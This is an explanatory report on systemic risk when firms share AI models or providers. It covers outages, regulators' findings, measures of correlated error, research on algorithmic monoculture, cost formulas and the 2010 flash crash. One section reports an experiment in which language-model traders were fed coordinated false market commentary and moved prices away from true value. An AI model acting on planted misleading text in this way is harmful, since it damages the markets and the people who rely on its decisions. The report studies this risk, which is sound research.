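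Good engineering can keep a firm running when a supplier it shares with other firms fails. In February 2017 an operator at Amazon's cloud business entered a wrong value and removed too many servers from its storage service, which took more than four hours to recover. Many companies' applications failed too. Netflix stayed available because its engineers had designed it to tolerate the failure of a component.

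The map also has to include indirect suppliers. In June 2025 a faulty update at Google Cloud caused many of its services to return errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company that carries and protects web traffic, then lost several services because one of them stored data with an outside supplier that failed in the same incident. A customer that bought from both companies to guard against an outage could have lost services from both.

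A haulier would struggle to draw this map alone. It knows its own vendor but may not know which cloud region the vendor's model runs in, and it has no right to see its rivals' contracts. Regulators and insurers are better placed because they can ask many firms the same questions. They would have to keep asking, since a vendor can change its model or cloud company without visibly changing the product.

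### Outages at AI providers

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic reported elevated errors across its Claude models. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) says the incident lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes and lists both the chatbot and the interface that other companies' products use to call the models. The failure affected only some users, but it occurred in the newest and largest models as well as the small, cheap ones, so if a firm's backup was another Claude model, that backup might have failed too.

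An incident on 3 September 2026 was more worrying, because three competing providers had confirmed problems at once. Tauschek gives the times, in US Eastern time:

| Service | Problems began | Problems ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 am | 12:16 pm |
| Grok | 9:30 am | Shortly after 1 pm |
| ChatGPT | 10:43 am | 12:55 pm |

All three had problems from 10:43 am to 12:16 pm. Outside monitoring also showed a shorter burst of failures at Google's Gemini, which Google did not confirm. When Tauschek wrote, there was no public evidence of a common cause, and the large cloud companies had reported no outage that would explain the failures.

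Chance alone seems an unlikely explanation, though it is possible. If each of three services had problems 1% of the time, and the problems were unrelated, all three would have problems at once for only about half a minute a year. The services may face their heaviest demand at the same hours, which would make trouble more likely at all of them. Tauschek also raises the possibility that users and software that could not reach one service switched to the next and overloaded it. A dependency map would not have predicted such a cascade.

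A backup is therefore less useful than it looks if everyone else has chosen the same one. If seven hauliers lose their main model and all switch to the same alternative, that model must handle the extra work just when they most need it.

### What financial authorities have found

Banks have to tell their supervisors more about their suppliers than hauliers do, so finance is a natural place to look for this kind of mapping. Weistroffer (2026) examines the subject in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, a special feature in the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The Review's foreword warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers".

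According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature found that banks and asset managers can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. One bank might use a model to detect fraud and another the same model to score loan applications, but both would lose it in an outage. A bank that lends to all ten hauliers is also exposed to an outage in their cloud region, even if it uses no AI itself.

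The feature calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The data has to come first, because supervisors cannot tell which providers are critical without knowing which firms rely on them. About 20% of enterprises in the European Union used some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, so any record of which firms rely on which providers would go out of date quickly.

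Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the world's financial system, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026. He warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The FSB (2026) urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them, or a technology they share, at the same time.

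The letter is mainly about deliberate attacks, so it is weak evidence about reliability failures. But the preparation for both is much the same. A bank that can restore its systems after an attack on its cloud provider is also better prepared for a faulty software update from that provider, like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage.

### Running different systems on the same cases

Two unrelated models can have the same blind spot, which a dependency map won't show. To find it, testers have to give both models the same work, under the conditions in which firms use them, and record the mistakes. The cases need answers that can be checked, such as whether a schedule gave every driver the legally required rest.

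Suppose two dispatching systems each plan 1,000 difficult mornings taken from old records, and each produces an unworkable schedule on 100 of them. If their errors were unrelated, both would fail on about 10 mornings (10% of 10% of 1,000). In fact both fail on 60, and on 45 of those they make the same mistake. Researchers use four main measures of shared error, three of which can be worked out from these figures:

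| Measure | How to work it out | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both err | Of the cases that both get wrong, the share in which they give the same wrong answer | 45 of 60, or 75% |
| Agreement corrected for accuracy | (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) | 0.56 |
| Correlation of residuals | Remove the part of each decision that the facts of the case explain, then correlate what is left | Needs decisions in the form of numbers |
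| Rejection by every system | The share of cases or people that all the systems get wrong | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |

The correction in the second row is necessary because accurate systems agree most of the time just because both are usually right. Two unrelated systems that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The two in the example match on 92%, since both are right on 860 mornings and both wrong on 60. That is 10 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.56. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the systems always succeed and fail together.

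Residuals are useful when a decision is an amount. If two systems decide how many spare lorries to hold back each day, both numbers will mostly follow the demand forecast, as expected. A system's residual is how far its number is above or below the one expected from the forecast. If both systems hold back more lorries than expected on the same days, their residuals are correlated.

The best measure depends on the harm. For a customer who needs a delivery, it is whether all ten hauliers fail on the same morning, even if each fails in a different way. For traders, the direction of the errors matters, because one trader buying too much partly offsets another selling too much. For job applicants, the measure closest to the harm is how often every system rejects the same person. If five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates, and their errors are unrelated, all five will reject about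 3 in every 10,000 good candidates. If all five use the same system, that number rises to 2,000, even though each employer is as accurate as before.

### Ways the test can mislead

A small test can easily miss joint failures. If all the systems fail together on two of 50 cases, the observed rate is 4%, but a true rate of 12% would still produce two or fewer such cases about one time in 20. Even 300 cases without a joint failure cannot rule out a rate of 1%. The serious failures in the haulage example are about that rare over a year of work, so testing on ordinary days would reveal little about them. Testers can choose difficult cases instead, as long as they don't treat the result as the rate for a normal week.

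Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good systems will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because such questions make up a growing share of the ones they still miss. Some of the shared error that researchers find in the best models may therefore come from the answer key.

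People also make the same mistakes as one another. Human dispatchers read the same weather forecasts, and on a very unusual morning most of them may get it wrong. A fair test compares ten AI systems with ten human dispatchers on the same cases, just as the delegation test counts only the extra probability of failure.

A shared weakness also causes a joint failure only when something triggers it at many firms at once. If all ten hauliers' systems misapply the rest rules for drivers who cross by ferry, but each haulier sends a lorry by ferry only now and then, the mistakes will be spread over months and customers will still have another firm to call. A snowstorm, by contrast, reaches every haulier on the same day. So an insurer can't use the 0.56 from the test as *r* in the pooling formula without first estimating how often the firms face the same difficult case at the same time.

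Zurich points out that shared failures can still be expensive when the pattern emerges slowly, through claims, complaints or lawsuits at companies that seem unrelated. An insurer covering all ten hauliers would pay for the ferry mistake ten times, even though no two crashes happened in the same week.

### From hiring software to language models

In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold trace the concern about algorithmic monoculture, the tendency of models with shared components to fail on the same inputs, to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

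*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure of shared failure, which divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. It found that systems trained on the same data shared more failures. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) then examined commercial text, image and speech systems across 11 datasets, and found that some people got a wrong result from every available system. Improvements to individual systems rarely helped those people.

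Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) extended the work to more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

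In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied 130 models and found a similar trend, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. The study's similarity measure corrects for accuracy and uses the probability that a model gives to each possible answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different options count as more alike than two that are each certain of a different one.

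Most of these results come from exam questions, which firms do not pay AI systems to answer, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, the two studies agree, which is a reason to doubt that a firm gets independent answers by buying from several good developers.

### An experiment with AI traders

A trade changes the price that everyone else sees, whereas a wrong exam answer has no effect on the next question. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how shared behaviour affects a market in three steps.

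The researchers first gave 7 language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then estimated how strongly each model responded to the price gap and removed that part of its trades. For example, if an asset is worth $120 and costs $100, a sensible trader buys because of the $20 gap. The residual is whatever the model does beyond its usual response to such a gap.

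The 7 models form 21 pairs, and the researchers calculated the correlation of residuals for each pair. More capable pairs had higher correlations. Capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs when the researchers measured capability by a chatbot ranking, and 58% when they used a knowledge and reasoning test. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

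Ross and colleagues apply the insurers' pooling formula to these residuals. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021. Averaging more models lowers the variance, but never below 0.010, roughly half the original. Averaging ten would lower it to about 0.011, so almost all the benefit of diversification comes from the first few models. If the models had been independent, averaging ten would have lowered the variance to 0.0021.

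The finding on capability deserves some caution. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of the results, and the standard significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study also had too few same-provider pairs to show that sharing a provider doesn't matter, and Kim and colleagues found that it does in a far larger sample. A residual isn't necessarily a mistake, because two capable models may both react sensibly to the same analyst's view, and the method would count this as correlated behaviour. Averaging five answers removes some of each model's random variation, so the shared part is probably smaller in a single trade.

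### Better prices, until everyone reads the same false news

In the second step, the researchers put AI traders into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

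Correlated behaviour helped here. As AI traders replaced random ones, the tracking error fell steadily for all three models tested. With only AI traders in the market, the error was about 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more forcefully on a price gap had lower errors, and Gemini was the most forceful.

In the third step, every AI trader read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was vague and conflicting, the AI traders still kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did, and all their orders pushed the price in the right direction. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. The tracking error then rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when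 all the traders were AIs. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42%, worse than chance, for Sonnet.

The experiment's design accounts for part of the damage, because a trader who fully believed the false commentary would price an asset worth $120 at between $92 and $96. More importantly, all three models gave the commentary considerable weight even though the correct value was available to them. This suggests that mixing models would offer little protection, but the experiment did not test a mixture, since each market contained copies of only one model.

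Each test reveals part of this failure. The traders were wrong together because they shared an information source, which a dependency map that listed data suppliers would have shown in advance. Measuring how strongly they reacted to bad information required running them. For the ten hauliers in the table, the equivalent would be a traffic feed that wrongly reports a motorway closed. The map would identify the feed as a common supplier, and a trial with a false closure would show how many of the systems send their lorries the long way round.

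The figures may not apply directly to real markets. The researchers repeated each condition only three to five times, with one asset and no human traders who might have profited from correcting the price. A real trading firm could also tell its system to ignore anonymous commentary. Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same pattern appears outside finance. The experiment still shows that testing models one at a time can miss the problem, because the same models improved or damaged the market depending on what they all read.

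### Training models to fail on different people

If several firms use models trained on the same data, it may be possible to train those models so that they don't all fail the same people. Cohen and colleagues study this mathematically for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer somebody a loan. They want a developer with one dataset to produce several models that are each accurate and rarely all wrong about the same person.

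Ideally, a developer would train each model on separate data. If each model has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant, five independently trained models will all do so only 0.03% of the time. But five times as much data may be expensive or may not exist, so Cohen and colleagues ask how much of the benefit a developer can get without it.

Whether retraining helps an applicant depends on why the models make the mistake. Training usually involves random choices, which start from a number called a seed. If those choices cause the error, retraining on the same data with a new seed gives the applicant a fresh chance. If the data cause it, every new model will make the same error, and only more data will help.

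Cohen and colleagues therefore look at replicable training methods, which almost always produce the same model from two different samples of data when the seed is the same. Since changing the data hardly matters, any variation between the models must come mostly from the seed, which the developer can easily change. The researchers prove that if the seeds vary, the chance of every model failing the same person shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

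The guarantee helps only people whom a single model would probably judge correctly. If a method wrongly rejects somebody 90% of the time, five independent attempts will all reject that person 59% of the time. The researchers show that an accurate method leaves few people in that position, but those few may have the most reason to complain.

Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career history. If the training data contain 1,000 people, there is a 37% chance that the data include nobody like them, and all the models may then reject such applicants because they have no examples to learn from. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 people and 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid some increase of this kind.

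Splitting the data into separate parts and training one model on each can work better than replicable training for a developer who mainly wants a low rate of joint failure across everybody. Each model then learns from less data, so the developer has to check that it is still accurate enough.

None of this has been shown to work for large language models, and retraining one several times would cost far more than retraining a small loan-screening model. The approach also works only if the developer gives different firms different models. If a vendor trained five models but sold only the most accurate one to all five employers, applicants would again have only a single chance.

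## Working out the cost of a joint failure

Using different models can make joint failures rarer, but it may mean paying for more data or accepting less accurate systems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more ten failures cost together than separately.

Sharing a model does not in itself change the average number of failures. Suppose each of the ten invented hauliers has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure caused by its AI system. Together they can expect 0.1 failures a year, whether they run ten unrelated systems or all use one model that fails for everybody at once. Only the pattern differs:

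| Hauliers that fail in a year | Ten unrelated systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% of years | 99% of years |
| One | 9.1% | Never |
| Two or more | 0.4% | 1%, and always all ten |

The shared model gives more years without any failure, so it looks better to anyone who only counts how often something goes wrong.

### Why ten failures can cost more than ten times as much as one

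When one haulier stops, the other nine can carry its most urgent loads. As more hauliers stop, more loads need a new carrier and fewer lorries are left to take them. If every haulier has 20% spare capacity, the slack runs out quickly:

| Hauliers stopped | Spare capacity at the others, in hauliers' worth of loads | Stranded loads that nobody can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 20% |
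| 5 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) use a similar idea in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. One of their four criteria for systemic risk is collective harm that exceeds the sum of the individual harms.

A simple way to represent this is to assume *k* simultaneous failures cost $10m × *k*². One failure still costs $10m, but two cost $40m and ten cost $1bn, with the tenth alone adding $190m. In practice, only some losses would grow like this, such as those from idle factories and overstretched hospitals. A wrecked lorry costs the same however many others crash that day.

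### The joint-failure formula

The expected yearly cost is $10m multiplied by the average value of *k*², written E[*k*²]. For *N* firms that each fail with probability *p*, and a correlation of *r* between any two firms' failures,

E[*k*²] = *Np* + *N*(*N* − 1)(*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)).

To see why, give each haulier a score of 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so *k* is the sum of the scores. Squaring *k* means multiplying every score by every score, including itself, and adding up the products. A score times itself is unchanged, so each of these *N* products averages *p*. The other *N*(*N* − 1) products each involve two different hauliers and equal 1 only if both fail. Two unrelated hauliers both fail with probability *p*², and a correlation of *r* adds *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) to that.

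For the ten hauliers, the formula gives:

| Correlation (*r*) | Chance that two given hauliers both fail | E[*k*²] | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated systems) | 0.01% | 0.109 | $1.09m |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 0.5545 | $5.5m |
| 1 (one shared model) | 1% | 1 | $10m |

The shared model's yearly chance of failure would have to be about nine times lower, about 0.11% instead of 1%, for its failures to cost no more on average than those of ten unrelated systems.

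This result depends on how the cost rises with the number of failures. If *k* failures cost $10m × *k*, the expected cost is $1m a year at every correlation, so sharing a model makes no difference to it. Sharing can even reduce the cost. A factory that needs a different part from each of the ten hauliers has to close if any one of them fails. That happens in 9.6% of years if the hauliers use unrelated systems, and in 1% if they share a model. Joint failures are especially expensive when the firms are substitutes for one another, and may be cheaper than separate ones when customers need all the firms at once.

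The formula also treats two failures in the same year as simultaneous, even if they are months apart. If a failure disrupts deliveries for only a week, unrelated failures will hardly ever overlap. Their expected cost then falls from $1.09m to almost exactly $1m, and the shared model has to be ten times more reliable.

### How much of the extra cost the hauliers bear

After a single failure, the haulier in the running example bears $6m of the $10m loss. If all ten hauliers fail at once and each still pays $6m, together they pay $60m of a $1bn loss, and their internalised share falls from 60% to 6%. In practice each might pay less than $6m, because customers can't threaten to switch when every other haulier has stopped too.

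The formula also implies that a haulier joining a shared model raises everyone's combined expected cost by about $0.2m a year for each firm already using it. The tenth to join therefore adds about $1.8m a year, while its own chance of failure stays at 1%. Delegating saves each haulier only $80,000 a year.

Most of the benefit of using different models comes from the first few, provided their failures are unrelated. Splitting the ten hauliers equally between two models cuts the expected cost from $10m to about $5m, and splitting them equally among five cuts it to about $2.1m. How evenly the hauliers are split matters as much as the number of models. If seven hauliers use one model, two use another and one uses a third, the cost is still about $5.4m.

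### What is safest for each bank may not be safest for the system

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied the same problem in banking in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank lowers its own risk of failure by spreading its money across many assets, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same assets and may fail together. Assuming that the damage rises faster than the number of failed banks, the researchers found that the safest arrangement for each bank could be worse for the system.

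An invented example with two banks and two assets shows how this can happen. Each year, each asset independently has a 4% chance of a moderate loss and a 2% chance of a severe one. A bank with all its money in one asset fails after either kind of loss. A bank that splits its money equally between the two fails only if either asset has a severe loss or both have moderate ones.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks split their money |
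|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 6% | 4.1% |
| Chance that both fail | 0.36% | 4.1% |
| E[*k*²] | 0.127 | 0.165 |

Splitting the money makes each bank about a third less likely to fail, but raises the expected cost to the system by about 30%. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would approve of the change.

The comparison with AI is close when a shared model is the most reliable one available, because each firm then becomes safer by choosing it. But a bank can find out which assets other banks hold more easily than a haulier can find out why two models make the same mistake.

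### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse choices

A shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing breaks down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two employers that each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking. The employers hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

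Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the many others are equally ordinary. The algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 62% of the time and second 15% of the time. Each recruiter ranks that candidate first only 55% of the time, but the two recruiters' mistakes are unrelated. If both employers use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 77% of the time. If both use their recruiters, one of them does so about 80% of the time, because the second recruiter often spots the outstanding candidate when the first has not.

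Each employer still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does:

| The other employer uses | Chance of hiring the outstanding candidate with the algorithm | With its own recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Its recruiter | 45.0% | 39.9% |

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this outcome, as long as two conditions hold:

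- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in each is better on average than its second choice.
- The employer that hires second does better if the first employer used a less accurate ranking.

These conditions do not always hold, though they sound natural. They hold when there are three candidates and the ranking errors follow a normal distribution. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place in a ranking by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one simulation with 15 candidates and more frequent large errors, the second employer did better sharing its rival's ranking than using an equally accurate independent one.

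The harm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples is also small. In one, with three candidates, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three employers and four candidates, each employer gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases with much larger losses, but only by including candidates who cost an employer more than they produce.

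Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that employers choosing freely achieve at least half the best possible total value, for any number of employers and any mix of shared and private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A loss of up to half would still be serious, and the limit applies only to the quality of hires, so it doesn't cover losses such as those from ten hauliers stopping on the same morning.

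### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan has since argued the other side in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which concludes that using one algorithm everywhere is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

The alternatives to a shared model make correlated mistakes too. Hiring managers at different firms, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. The mistakes of ten human dispatchers, or ten separate AI systems, are therefore probably correlated. If their correlation is 0.3, their joint failures cost about $3.8m a year, and a shared model needs to be only 2.7 times more reliable to match them.

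A single model is also easier to inspect and repair. Hedden and Raghavan note that when there is only one algorithm, its ranking directly determines the outcome, so discrimination may be easier to find than it would be across several different systems. The same could be true of dispatching errors. If ten hauliers can each spend $100,000 a year on testing, a shared system could get $1m, ten times what each separate system would get. When an error appears at one haulier, the developer can correct it for all ten.

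These advantages might make a shared model several times more reliable, though nine times would be hard to reach. For comparison, Waymo's cars have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A central repair helps most with faults that first show up on a small scale. It comes too late if the first sign of a fault is all ten hauliers stopping, and the channel that delivers repairs can also deliver a faulty update to everyone, as CrowdStrike's did.

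The argument for a shared system is strongest when that system is an ensemble, which combines the judgements of several models. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, an ensemble chose better candidates than separate algorithms, because every decision drew on all the available information. Separate algorithms were a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

An ensemble could help the hauliers too. Suppose a tenth of each system's 1% risk comes from one fault that all ten systems share, and the rest is unrelated. The expected cost is about $2m a year if the systems run separately. If all the hauliers follow a majority vote of the ten systems, the unrelated mistakes almost never get a majority. That leaves the shared fault, with a 0.1% chance of a $1bn loss, or $1m a year. But someone has to build and run all ten systems, and the software that counts the votes could fail.

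Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to sharing is that it discourages experiment. If one system serves everybody and a good option does badly in its first few trials, the system may stop choosing it and never correct the mistake. For example, a shared dispatcher might stop using a mountain road after two unlucky delays, whereas some of ten separate dispatchers would probably keep using it. They prove that, over a long enough period, groups that learn separately are more likely to identify the better of two options. Large online platforms avoid part of this problem by testing options that look slightly worse.

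### When applicants gain from a common algorithm

The earlier example, in which five employers that share a system all reject the same good candidates, assumes that employers keep the same pass mark and leave jobs empty. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) instead assumes that employers fill a fixed number of jobs. Sharing an algorithm then doesn't change how many people are left without a job, because employers that share one lower their pass mark until every job is filled.

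In Peng and Garg's model, every applicant has a true value, but employers see only an estimate with random error. Applicants' preferences among employers are also random. With a common algorithm, anyone whose score is high enough gets an offer from every employer they apply to, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice. With separate evaluations, an applicant may pass at their third choice but fail at their first.

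A common algorithm also helps people who cannot afford many applications. It removes the advantage others get from applying widely, since each extra application is another chance of a lucky score only when institutions evaluate applicants separately. This could matter for American university admissions, where students who submitted 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

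Despite these gains, a common algorithm leaves employers and some good applicants worse off. When many employers evaluate applicants separately, almost all the places go to the best people, provided very large errors are rare enough. With a common algorithm, one bad score can exclude an excellent applicant everywhere. Such an applicant may have a better chance of getting their first choice but a worse chance of getting any place.

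The comparison assumes that the common algorithm and the separate evaluations have errors of the same size. Peng and Garg do not consider bias against a particular group, which a common algorithm could spread to every employer. The assumption of random preferences seems less important, because simulations in which applicants mostly wanted the same employers gave results in the same direction. The assumption of a fixed number of places matters more. It is reasonable for universities and many jobs, but the number of undelivered loads is not fixed when ten hauliers stop.

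### Estimating the inputs

Changing one input at a time shows which matter most for the hauliers. The last column gives how many times more reliable the shared model must be to match separate systems.

| Assumption | Separate systems, cost a year | Shared model, cost a year | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.09m | $10m | 9.2 times |
| Chance of failure is 2%, not 1% | $2.36m | $20m | 8.5 times |
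| Separate systems have a correlation of 0.1 | $1.98m | $10m | 5.0 times |
| Separate systems have a correlation of 0.4 | $4.65m | $10m | 2.1 times |
| The loss per failed haulier never exceeds $30m | $1.09m | $3m | 2.8 times |
| Cost is proportional to the number of failures | $1m | $1m | Equal |

An error in *p* changes the estimated cost but hardly affects the comparison, while an error in the correlation or the cost curve can change the decision.

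The number of firms, *N*, should include only firms that could replace one another. A haulier with refrigerated lorries may have only three substitutes, even if a hundred hauliers work in the region.

A dependency map and tests on the same cases help to estimate the correlation, *r*, but the hauliers should calculate the cost for a range of values. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different model families on forecasting questions. If the hauliers' failures had the same correlations, changing from one model to several would cut the expected cost from about $7.1m to $4.7m, a reduction of about a third, compared with 89% under the original figures. Changing suppliers may reduce the cost even less with the best models, since Ross and colleagues found that more capable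 models behave more alike.

The most useful point to estimate on the cost curve is the cost if all ten hauliers stopped. Strikes, snowstorms and fuel shortages offer some evidence because they keep many lorries off the road at once. Customers can also say how long their stock would last and whom they would call. The curve may flatten at the top because a factory that has already closed loses nothing more when another haulier stops.

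The total loss also depends on how long the disruption lasts. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which language models make the choices while prices, capacities and ratings respond. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules. If higher prices quickly bring in lorries from another region, a formula based on the first morning will overstate the total loss.

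A study of fertiliser advice shows how much such estimates depend on unmeasured inputs. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, compared models for five cereal crops in Morocco. When many farms use one model, its errors push them all towards too much or too little fertiliser. Belgaid assumed that the resulting cost rises with the square of the combined error.

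With many farms and two models whose errors are unrelated, some farms should switch to the second-best model if the weight on this joint cost, relative to the farms' own losses, exceeds

(how much worse the second-best model is) ÷ (2 × the share of the best model's error common to all its users).

For example, if the second-best model's error is 20% larger than the best model's, and a quarter of the best model's error is common to all farms, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. Across the five crops, the threshold ranged from 0.35 to 2.34. It is lower, and diversity is much easier to justify, when the second-best model is nearly as accurate as the best.

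Belgaid's main calculation sets the weight at 20 and lets the average error rise by at most 10%. Mixing models then lowers the modelled loss by between 11% and 42%, depending on the crop. Between 57% and 92% of farms still use the best model. If the common errors of different models have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction falls to between 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 it almost disappears. Belgaid chose illustrative values for the weight, the common share of error and the correlations, because they cannot be worked out from ordinary accuracy scores. Measuring the common errors would take repeated observations across regions, seasons or retrained models, and measuring the cost of a joint failure would take separate evidence on markets and environmental damage.

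## How one failure spreads: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

The joint-failure formula takes the correlation between firms' failures as given, but in a cascade the firms create that correlation by reacting to what others have just done. The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and soon regained most of the loss. No news released in those minutes could explain the crash.

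The official account of the crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published its final findings on 30 September 2010.

### An order with no limit on price or time

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Someone who sells an E-mini gains if the index falls and loses if it rises. A fund that owns shares can therefore hedge by selling E-minis, so that a gain on the contracts offsets a fall in the shares.

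At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a fund manager started selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1bn. Reuters named the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Waddell & Reed would not confirm this, but said its managers had sold 75,000 contracts that day because they feared that Europe's debt crisis would reach the United States.

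The manager used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the same firm had used both human traders and programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. Much of the E-mini's volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less and try not to hold much for long. If one such firm buys a contract and sells it to another, which sells it to a third, the volume rises each time even though none of them wants to keep the contract. The extra volume made the sell program sell faster.

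A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other people trade *B* contracts a minute among themselves. Each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times, including the program's own sale, before it reaches somebody who keeps it. If the program sells *S* contracts a minute, total volume is *B* + *mS*. The program's sales settle where they equal 9% of that volume:

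*S* = 0.09*B* ÷ (1 − 0.09*m*).

| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Contracts the program sells a minute, if *B* is 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 3,273 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | No limit: sales grow by about 8% a minute |

The feedback did make the program sell faster, but it sold fastest after prices had hit bottom. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the bottom, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while prices were recovering, at more than twice that rate.

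### Five seconds without trading

A market's buy-side depth is the number of contracts that buyers are currently offering to take, at all prices, and it limits how many can be sold at once. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, said that depth in the E-mini began the day at about 100,000 contracts and was below 50,000 by mid-afternoon. It was 15,000 at 2:40 pm and 1,000 about four minutes later, enough to absorb only about $55m of sales.

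Most of the drop in offers was hard to see from the current price. Offers close to that price had stayed stable for most of the day, and the gap between buying and selling prices remained narrow even as prices fell. The offers that disappeared were lower offers to buy, which would have stopped a large fall.

The high-frequency traders could not replace those buyers. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 pm they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. According to the staffs of the two regulators, they were quickly reselling contracts to each other.

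| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 pm | The E-mini begins its steepest fall, of about 5% |
| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange stops trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading restarts and the price steadies |
| 2:46–2:50 pm | Some shares fall to a cent and recover |
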